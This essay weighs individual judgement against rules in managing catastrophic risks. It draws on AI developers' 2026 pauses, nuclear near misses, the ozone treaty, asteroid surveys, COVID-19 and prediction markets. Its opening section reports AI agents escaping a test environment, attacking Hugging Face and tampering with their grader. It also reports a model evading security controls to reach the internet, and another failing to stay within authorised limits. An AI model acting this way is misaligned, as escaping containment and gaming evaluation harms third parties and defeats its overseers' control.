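AI developers are an unusually good test case because several of them say publicly that their product could be catastrophic. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies kept building more capable systems.

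Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new policy, Anthropic therefore need not pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect developers to skimp most on safety.

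In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, according to Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

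OpenAI responded by slowing down. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted that run on 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after another model got round security controls and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said this pause "came at a competitive cost". Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

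On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

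Governments were less enthusiastic. Trump rejected a slowdown, though six companies later signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

On 30 November, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Anthropic also postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model to make later ones more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research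 continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. The same day, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster rivals.

### Trapped, unconvinced or free to choose

One reading of this record is that competition keeps people who sincerely believe in the danger from stopping. Anthropic's February policy supports this reading, because it made the company's willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors. So does OpenAI's complaint about the cost of its September pause. However, a developer that simply wanted to carry on would also blame its rivals. A better test is whether a company wants rules that would bind everyone, itself included. Amodei has asked Congress for mandatory audits and a regulator with the power to block a release. OpenAI's November statement did not specify government's role or the consequences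 for a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article. The idea that competition constrains sincere believers therefore fits Anthropic's recent requests better than OpenAI's, although critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation to keep competitors out.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is sceptical of executives who propose to restrain themselves. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he observes that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Karpf also notes that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for his evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since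 hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That contract gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

The share sale is weaker evidence of disbelief in the danger than it looks, because someone who thinks the most careful company should lead the field would also want to raise money. Amodei's own description of the danger is better evidence. He wrote in November that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In September he said he had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023 because the AI of the time was too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later systems. A person with these views could sign the extinction statement and keep building AI without being trapped or insincere. He may instead be wrong about how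 far care can reduce the risk.

If he is, better judgement might still change what he does, but he has strong reasons not to reconsider. A chief executive would lose his life's work if he decided that his product was too dangerous to build, whereas most of the harm from wrongly deciding that it was safe would fall on other people. Caplan's rational irrationality was about voters who gain almost nothing from accuracy, but this executive stands to lose by it. Competition can also work through people's convictions. Amodei hopes that a careful company will inspire others to copy its safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He concedes that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade if even the most careful company is not nearly careful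 enough.

OpenAI's decision to stop training and Anthropic's decision to wait until January are the best evidence that individual judgement still matters. No law required either pause, and Meta was speeding up in the same market. If racing had been the best choice whatever anyone else did, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* claims, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should have paused.

Even so, the pauses with a stated length lasted weeks, and OpenAI's followed alarming incidents. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has selfish reasons to pause, including avoiding lawsuits and angry customers. Anthropic's delay also didn't obviously hurt the company. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, UA.News reports, though a broker recommended them and they joined a major index the same day. Some commentators think slower spending on new models would please investors anyway.

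The pauses are also compatible with competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of most of their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that cares only about profit may pause, then resume as its rival catches up. If a company held back while a competitor overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence of independent judgement. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, when it will also know how much ground its rivals have gained.

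## Four past dangers and what decided each

AI developers are still racing, so nobody can tell yet whether judgement or rules will restrain them. Four older dangers have known outcomes: nuclear false alarms, ozone depletion, asteroid impacts and COVID-19. For each, one can ask who knew about the danger, how that knowledge reached people who could act, who gained from acting, and whether a person or a rule decided the result.

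### Two Soviet officers

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships surrounded a submerged Soviet submarine called B-59. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. They dropped loud but harmless practice depth charges to make it surface. According to Peace News, the United States had told Moscow what this signal meant, and the message had reached B-59. But the submarine then lost contact with the outside world for two days, and its crew could hardly tell practice charges from real ones.

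The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

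Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, described a crisis that occurred after B-59 surfaced. In his version, which the National Security Archive (2022) reports, Savitsky met low-flying aircraft, searchlights and gunfire, and thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

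Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo and did not mention his own part. He said only that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Three officers on board agreed that Savitsky had ordered the torpedo prepared, so that order is fairly well supported. Arkhipov probably helped to stop him, but the evidence is indirect.

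The rules for firing the torpedo are also unclear. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov. Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes this as a private agreement among the three men. According to an earlier account from the National Security Archive, an officer on another submarine warned the captain, Nikolay Shumkov, that he could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. If the navy required three officers to agree, its rule gave Arkhipov the power to refuse, though he still had to use it. If the men made the agreement themselves, the navy deserves little credit. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, could sail on only one of its four submarines, each of which carried a nuclear torpedo.

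Shumkov told his men that he did not intend to use his torpedo, because they "would go up with it". He would have been among the first to die from his own mistake, so his incentives were much better than a laboratory board's.

Twenty-one years later, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Chatham House, a London research institute, has reconstructed his reasoning. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because he did not think the system could be that reliable in those conditions. No radar had confirmed the launches, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds at 50/50. Sunlight had triggered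 the satellites' sensors.

Petrov was an engineer who had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Chatham House considers his character and training central to the outcome. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), praises the decision but does not think it averted a war. He argues that at least three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the warning, and that Soviet forces did not plan to launch on a warning alone. At most, he says, the general staff would have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, with no launch until warheads exploded on Soviet soil.

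Podvig's account of the procedure is convincing, but it is harder to know what frightened leaders would have done after issuing that command. He says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Still, Petrov was probably one of several barriers, while in both accounts of B-59 the last barrier was the judgement of a few men on one submarine.

The Soviet system was also bad at learning from these events. The submarine commanders left B-59's crisis out of the report they drafted for Moscow that winter, and tried to keep it quiet for almost forty years. Petrov's alarm stayed secret until the 1990s. He later explained that the state could not have decorated him without blaming someone, above all the people who designed the warning system.

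### Safeguards that cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding safeguards can cause accidents, so it isn't a sure way to depend less on who is on duty. In a conference paper, also called *Limits of safety*, he gave three reasons why organisations that manage nuclear weapons can't be completely safe. Backups in a complex organisation often share a hidden weakness, so a single fault disables them all. When the parts of an organisation depend closely on each other, one failure quickly leads to others. And people protect their own interests, which makes it harder to learn from accidents.

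In November 1961, the headquarters of the American bomber force lost its communication lines to the command that watched for missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The lines were supposed to follow separate routes, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The crew of a bomber circling near a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, radioed the station and reported that there had been no attack.

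The bomber patrol was useful that night but also dangerous. In January 1968, a bomber on the same patrol crashed near Thule with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, Sagan argued, American commanders might have taken it for the start of a Soviet attack.

Extra checks can also make each person less careful. In August 2007, an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its pilots thought carried conventional warheads. Sagan explains in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that nobody double-checked the missiles because everybody assumed someone else would.

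If one careful inspector misses 10% of errors, three equally careful inspectors working independently would all miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. If each relies on the others and misses half of all errors, all three will miss the same one 12.5% of the time, which is worse than having one careful inspector. But three inspectors are still better than one careful inspector as long as each misses fewer than about 46% of errors.

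Sagan made a similar argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* about adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks, giving three explanations for why more guards may bring less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of them. But as Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and extra guards may still help substantially.

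A check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the system it is checking. In June 1980, American screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. Officers held a conference, as the rules required, and looked at the raw data from the warning systems, which showed no launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* traces the fault to a single computer chip. A second screen fed by the same chip could have repeated the error, but the raw data exposed it. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage in which Sagan attributes the problems to the inherent limits of organisational safety rather than to incompetence.

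### A treaty that made joining worthwhile

Scientists shared what they knew about the ozone layer much more openly. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published research showing that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Ozone absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but international talks moved slowly, and a 1985 convention committed governments to little beyond research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed the *Montreal Protocol*, which required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998.

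The producers had much to lose. DuPont, the largest, led the industry's opposition to further controls from 1975 to 1986, according to Smith (1998). It then changed its position. A company statement, DuPont (1986), said substitutes could be on sale in large volumes within about five years, given the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had provided. In March 1988, DuPont announced it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's annual CFC sales at $600 million, about a quarter of the world's supply.

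DuPont said that new scientific findings had changed its mind. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that its economic interests mattered too, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and a treaty would create a more profitable market for substitutes. The two explanations are compatible, and the timing fits both. But DuPont's interests help explain why the treaty succeeded, since the treaty also bound its competitors and so let DuPont sell substitutes without losing customers to cheaper CFCs.

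Sunstein (2019) notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that for some countries, including the United States, protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile even if they acted alone. This was true even though the ozone layer is a public good, and states might have been expected to leave the cost to others. It was harder to bring in countries that used few CFCs but would need many more refrigerators as they grew richer.

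The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but it also banned trade in CFCs with countries that neither joined nor followed its controls. Members could restrict trade in products that contained CFCs, and perhaps even in products made using them. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) treats South Korea, which joined in 1992, as the most important example of the effect. Korea could probably have produced all the CFCs it needed, but it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

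A year after Korea joined, the members decided not to restrict products made with CFCs that did not contain any. Experts had found that traces of CFCs in electronics were often undetectable, so nobody could have enforced part of the threat that Korea faced. A threat can evidently influence a government before anyone finds out whether it is practical, but it is risky for a treaty to rely on that.

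India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's people, wanted money before they would join. Richer members set up a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million to cover India and China. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners, which made joining more attractive. In terms of the earlier laboratory games, the trade rules and the fund changed the payoffs. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the different incentives. Brack reports that even the negotiators disagreed about whether the trade rules were mainly meant to attract members or to stop CFC factories from moving abroad.

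The treaty also changed with the evidence. Expert panels reviewed the science and the available substitutes, and members could bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already covered without each ratifying the change. Developed countries had originally agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by 1998, but they ended almost all of it by 1996. By 1993, world production and consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, had fallen by about 60%.

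Scientists can also check for cheating by sampling the air. Montzka and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell from a distance whether a laboratory has made a dangerous virus.

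### An asteroid survey that nobody opposed

Asteroids were an easier problem politically. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. In July 1994, people with telescopes watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. That month, a US congressional committee called for a catalogue of large objects that might threaten the Earth. In 1998, NASA set itself ten years to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. It reached the target slightly late, and in 2011 it estimated that astronomers had found 911 of about 981, or 93%.

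Finding the asteroids showed that the known ones were not about to hit the Earth, though it did not change their paths. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, and at 1 in 120,000 in the next hundred years, given what the surveys had found.

The programme was cheap enough to make sense for the United States alone. A chance of 1 in 6,000 per century is about 1 in 600,000 per year. If such an impact would kill 75 million Americans, the expected loss is 125 American lives a year. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search as late as 2009, or $32,000 for each of those lives. American regulators are commonly willing to spend millions of dollars to prevent one death. This comparison assumes that early warning would let people prevent the impact, but the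 survey would still be well worth the money if warning worked only one time in ten.

The search for asteroids also hurt no powerful group. No company's sales depended on asteroids, and nobody lost a grant when an astronomer found one. Astronomers gained telescopes and data, and anyone with a good telescope could check their discoveries. Few other measures against extinction have all these advantages.

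In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target, to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA's Inspector General reported in *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) that the agency had found only about 10% of them, although its budget for the search had risen tenfold in five years. NASA missed the deadline with more than half still to find. Nobody had lobbied against the search, but Congress had not provided enough money to meet the deadline. One of these smaller asteroids could destroy a city or a region, but it would not cause an existential catastrophe.

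### COVID-19 in well-prepared countries

After the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. By December 2019, doctors in Wuhan were seeing patients with a new kind of pneumonia. The police reprimanded one doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. Local health officials kept cases out of the reporting system because they did not want to send bad news to their superiors, The New York Times reported in *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed.* (2020).

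Formal preparation did not obviously help other countries much either. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. By the end of September 2021, the United States had recorded about 700,000 deaths from COVID-19.

Two bad results could be exceptions, but *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries. It estimated their infection and death rates up to September 2021, adjusting for influences such as the population's age and the seasons. A country's score on the preparedness rankings had no meaningful association with its infection rate or with the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had lower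 infection rates. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people.

The researchers calculated that, if these associations were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and raising trust in government to Denmark's level would have prevented about 13%.

These figures come from observational data, so they depend on the large assumption that trust itself reduces infections. A government that runs good hospitals and punishes corruption may both earn trust and control infections better, in which case a campaign to raise trust alone would achieve little. People under authoritarian governments may not tell surveyors what they think of their government. Many countries tested few people, so the researchers estimated infections with a model. Even after they accounted for all these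 influences, most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

The finding about preparedness also depends on what one measures. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*, compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, which include those never recorded as COVID-19. After adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. Some of the researchers had helped create the index and had an interest in defending it, but counting excess deaths is a sensible way to deal with poor testing. The rankings may therefore have predicted more than *The Lancet*'s analysis suggests, though they clearly did not predict how badly the United States would do.

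Trust does not fit neatly into either side of the 2009 dispute, because it is not a reasoning skill and a government can't create it just by changing a rule. But it affects whether rules work. A person who expects others to stay home when ill has more reason to do so herself, much as a laboratory in a trust dilemma holds back when it expects its rival to.

### Minutes and decades

The cases point to different answers partly because people had different amounts of time. Savitsky and Petrov had minutes, and Savitsky could not contact Moscow. No treaty or market could have decided for them in that time, though rules made beforehand determined who was in the room and whose consent they needed. Governments took thirteen years from the first warning about CFCs to agree on a treaty, and could try weak measures before stronger ones. Astronomers looking for dangerous asteroids had even longer, because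 a large impact is very unlikely in any one decade. In early 2020, governments had a few weeks, which was long enough to use existing plans but not to build laboratories or earn trust.

The ozone treaty and the asteroid survey are therefore the best evidence for rules when a danger develops slowly, outsiders can check the facts, and those who would lose from the rules are few or can be won over. An engineered virus could spread within weeks of an accident that its makers wanted to hide. Rules could still help prevent that accident, but they would have to be in place beforehand and work without the kind of public evidence that exposed cheating on CFCs.

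### Why surviving cases can mislead

*How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that between January 1979 and June 1980 American officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 148 because their displays seemed to indicate a possible attack. People remember Petrov because he was right, but almost nobody knows the names of the officers who attended these conferences. Anyone who assesses the value of individual judgement from Petrov and Arkhipov will overlook all the alarms that ordinary procedure resolved.

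They may also overlook the times when judgement failed. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, controllers in the same Soviet armed forces mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane. Chatham House notes that the fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, but the controllers did not treat this as a warning. They ordered him to fire, and all 269 people on board died. Successful rules also attract more attention than failed ones, so a textbook is more likely to describe the ozone treaty than an agreement that achieved nothing.

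Extinction creates a deeper problem, because nobody would be left to study it. If 1,000 Earth-like planets each went through ten crises, with a 10% chance of extinction in each crisis, about 349 would survive all ten. Their historians would find ten crises and no extinction, just as they would on a planet where the crises had never been dangerous. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this effect an "anthropic shadow" in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for it, because people are arguably also more likely to find themselves alive if the danger was small.

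The problem is smaller for the four cases here, because COVID-19 never threatened to kill everyone and even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record what went wrong. But that also makes these cases less like the dangers that matter most. Near misses are more useful evidence because people survive to count them, but only if those involved report them. Historians still expect to learn more about B-59 when Russia declassifies its documents on the submarines' mission.

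## The record of institutional reforms

The ozone treaty and the asteroid survey each dealt with one danger. Other reformers want to improve how governments handle danger in general, through markets that pay people for accurate forecasts, officials who represent future generations, or outside scrutiny of powerful companies. Governments have experimented with all three.

### Buying a forecast

Members of a safety board often have no reason to share what they know, and sometimes have a reason to hide it. A prediction market lets them profit by revealing it. Hanson proposes subsidizing the market through an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and covers its losses with a sponsor's money.

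In his best-known version, a trader who moves the price of a $1 contract from p to q gains b × ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't (a negative gain is a loss). Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the sponsor sets how much money is at stake by choosing b. Suppose b is 100 in the earlier dam example, where the contract costs 30 cents and the engineer puts the chance of failure at 50%.

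1. She buys contracts until the price reaches 50 cents. She will gain $51 if the dam fails and lose $34 if it holds, so she expects to gain about $8.70.
2. If she pushed the price on to 60 cents, she would gain $69 or lose $56, and would expect to gain only about $6.70. She does best by stopping at her honest estimate.
3. Anyone who disagrees with her can move the price again on the same terms.
4. When the answer is known, the sponsor covers the difference between the traders' gains and losses. If the price started at 50 cents, this can't exceed 100 × ln 2, or $69, however many people trade.

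The sponsor therefore knows in advance the most that the forecast can cost.

### A market that never opened

DARPA, the American Defense Department's research agency, funded a test called the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson helped design it and tells its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how stable Saudi Arabia would be if American troops left, which would have given officials a forecast of a policy's effects before they chose it.

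In an early trial without the automated market maker, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades. With so many possible combinations, two people probably seldom wanted to trade the same one. The designers then tested a market maker that could handle combinations. In five-minute laboratory sessions, six traders used it to set 255 separate prices, and it was more accurate than the alternatives.

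Public trading was due to begin in January 2004. On 28 July 2003, two senators accused the project of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. One of them, Ron Wyden, called it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", as *A CASE FOR TERROR FUTURES?* (2003) reports. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next morning.

Hanson says the accusation was false and that nobody in Congress asked the team whether it was true. But a sample screen on the project's website listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat among possible questions. DARPA's notice, *FUTUREMAP PROGRAM CANCELED* (2003), also describes the wider research programme as an attempt to predict terrorist attacks and so prevent them. The senators' reading therefore had some basis, though the fear that terrorists would profit was far-fetched, because the designers had limited each bet to a few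 tens of dollars.

The market never opened, so its cancellation is not evidence of how accurate it would have been. The cancellation suggests that a reform can fail because of how it sounds, before anyone finds out whether it works. But the market might have been cancelled anyway, because the Senate had already voted to cut off the responsible office's funding over an unrelated surveillance project.

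### Forecasts that officials did not use

In 2010, American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One person who knew the programme estimated that finished intelligence reports cited it only 10 to 20 times before its funding ran out in 2020.

The US intelligence community's prediction market seems to have been fairly accurate. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with the market's forecasts on the same questions. The reports used words such as "likely", so the researchers asked other experienced analysts what probability each passage implied. The market was more accurate than the reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community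 prediction market* (2019) objects that traders chose to take part, learned how accurate they had been and could keep updating their forecasts, which analysts writing an urgent report may be unable to do. The market's advantage may therefore come partly from its members and their practice, not from the trading rule.

Even so, an agency that wanted better forecasts had good reason to look at the market. To find out why so few did, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Their answers often included more than one reason:

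| Obstacle | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People distrusted a method they could not follow | 8% |

One interviewee thought middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. Another pointed out that the market gave a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's. A former analyst said he had taken the forecasters for bored colleagues without a real job. The market also had no agency committed to running it. The council that writes the most important intelligence assessments took it over and then gave it back to IARPA, whose leaders said their job was research, not running a permanent service.

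Samotin and colleagues found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and people's explanations for a failure may be wrong. The pattern is still plausible because most of it concerns incentives. It also bears on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module to their analysts, but no interviewee knew of any finished report that used the project's combined forecasts. The module may have been easier to accept because training doesn't change anyone's rank. An organisation can therefore adopt training to improve individual reasoning but ignore a method for pooling judgements, even when pooling brings the larger gain.

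Some officials had a better reason for ignoring the forecasts. One interviewee said that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Such officials might have been more interested in forecasts of what each option would lead to, which the Policy Analysis Market would have offered.

Most interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, a later policy memo, again urged American intelligence agencies to use crowd forecasting. Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. The Economist reported that the platform gathered more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year, but that figure doesn't show whether any minister acted on one.

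### Vote on goals, bet on means

Futarchy would deal with neglected forecasts by taking away the officials' power to neglect them. Hanson set it out in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*

1. Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. It might combine income, health and leisure.
2. Somebody proposes a policy, such as compulsory inspections of virus laboratories.
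3. Traders bet on how high welfare will be if the policy passes, and separately on how high it will be if it doesn't.
4. If the market clearly expects more welfare with the policy, the policy becomes law.
5. Years later, officials measure welfare and settle the bets about the path the country took. They cancel the bets about the other path.

Conditional prices can mislead because a policy may be correlated with bad outcomes without causing them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious leak has occurred. Inspections would cut expected deaths from 100 to 80 if there has been a leak, and from 10 to 8 if there hasn't. The government orders inspections 90% of the time after a leak and 10% of the time otherwise. Before anyone knows whether there has been a leak, accurate traders will expect about 73 deaths if the government orders inspections and 19 if it doesn't, although inspections save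 lives in both cases. The problem is smaller if the market itself decides, because traders will know about any leak by the time the final prices determine the decision. It would be serious if officials consulted the market but made the decision themselves.

Critics also worry that a rich company could buy the policy it wants by pushing up the price. Hanson replies that better-informed traders could easily profit from such an attempt. In an experiment that he, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, traders with a bonus for raising the price did not make it less accurate, because the others expected the attempt and traded against it. But the participants were students with a few dollars at stake, and a company with billions at stake might try harder. The choice of welfare measure would also be politically contested, since anything it left out would not count when policies were chosen.

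A more basic difficulty is that bets on human survival do not reveal how likely extinction is. A contract that pays $1 in 2050 if humanity survives is worth the same as an ordinary bond that pays $1 in 2050, whether a buyer thinks the risk is 1% or 20%, because neither pays anything if humanity dies out. Hanson has suggested a market for places in refuges, which should become more valuable as danger grows, but that would not work for dangers no refuge could withstand. Markets on smaller events, such as laboratory accidents, avoid the problem, but someone must still judge how an accident might lead to extinction.

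The main trials of futarchy so far have been in cryptocurrency. MetaDAO, an organisation that runs on a blockchain, has used conditional markets since 2023 to decide on proposals, judging them by the expected price of its own token. In 2025 Optimism, another blockchain project, ran a play-money test of futarchy for choosing which projects should receive grants, and the traders greatly overestimated how much the projects would grow. These organisations can agree on a goal that is simple to measure, which would be harder for a country. No national government has let such markets decide its policies. In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that the world still lacks governance mechanisms of proven competence, and calls for far more effort to find some.

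### Offices for people not yet born

Even a perfect forecast of harm to future people gives a government little reason to act, because those people can't vote. Some countries have created a body to argue for them. The best-known examples have had very different powers:

| Body | What it could do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Respond to the government's regular report on the future, but seldom handle bills | Became permanent in 2000 |
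| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, from 2001 | Demand information and ask for time to comment on bills | Parliament did not replace the commissioner in 2006 and later abolished the office |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations, from 2008 | Investigate complaints and take part in court cases | A new constitution turned the commissioner into a deputy of a general ombudsman in 2012 |
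| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, from 2016 | Make recommendations that public bodies must follow or explain why not | Still in office |

Finland's committee consists of members of parliament, so it can bring long-term questions to people who will later vote on laws. But its members still have to win elections, and the committee can't block anything. Its visible output is reports, which may have led to better laws, but it is very hard to tell which laws would have been different without the committee.

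The Israeli commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, had more leverage. He could delay a bill by requesting time to comment, so ministries had a reason to negotiate with him early. Members of parliament complained about the cost of his office and its interference in their work, and they let the office lapse after a single term. Hungary's commissioner could challenge particular projects, but he lost much of his independence within four years.

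Four cases are too few to establish that such offices survive only if they are harmless. The Hungarian case supports the idea only weakly, because the government was rewriting the whole constitution at the time and merged other specialist ombudsmen into the same office. The Israeli case supports it better, because the politicians whom the commissioner could delay were the ones who ended his job.

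The Well-being of Future Generations Act (2015) sets seven goals for Wales, such as better health and greater equality, and requires public bodies to take account of the long term in their decisions. The Future Generations Commissioner can review how they do so, but can't fine or overrule them. When campaigners tried to use the Act to stop a council from closing a school, a High Court judge treated its duties as general and aspirational, which makes them difficult to enforce in court.

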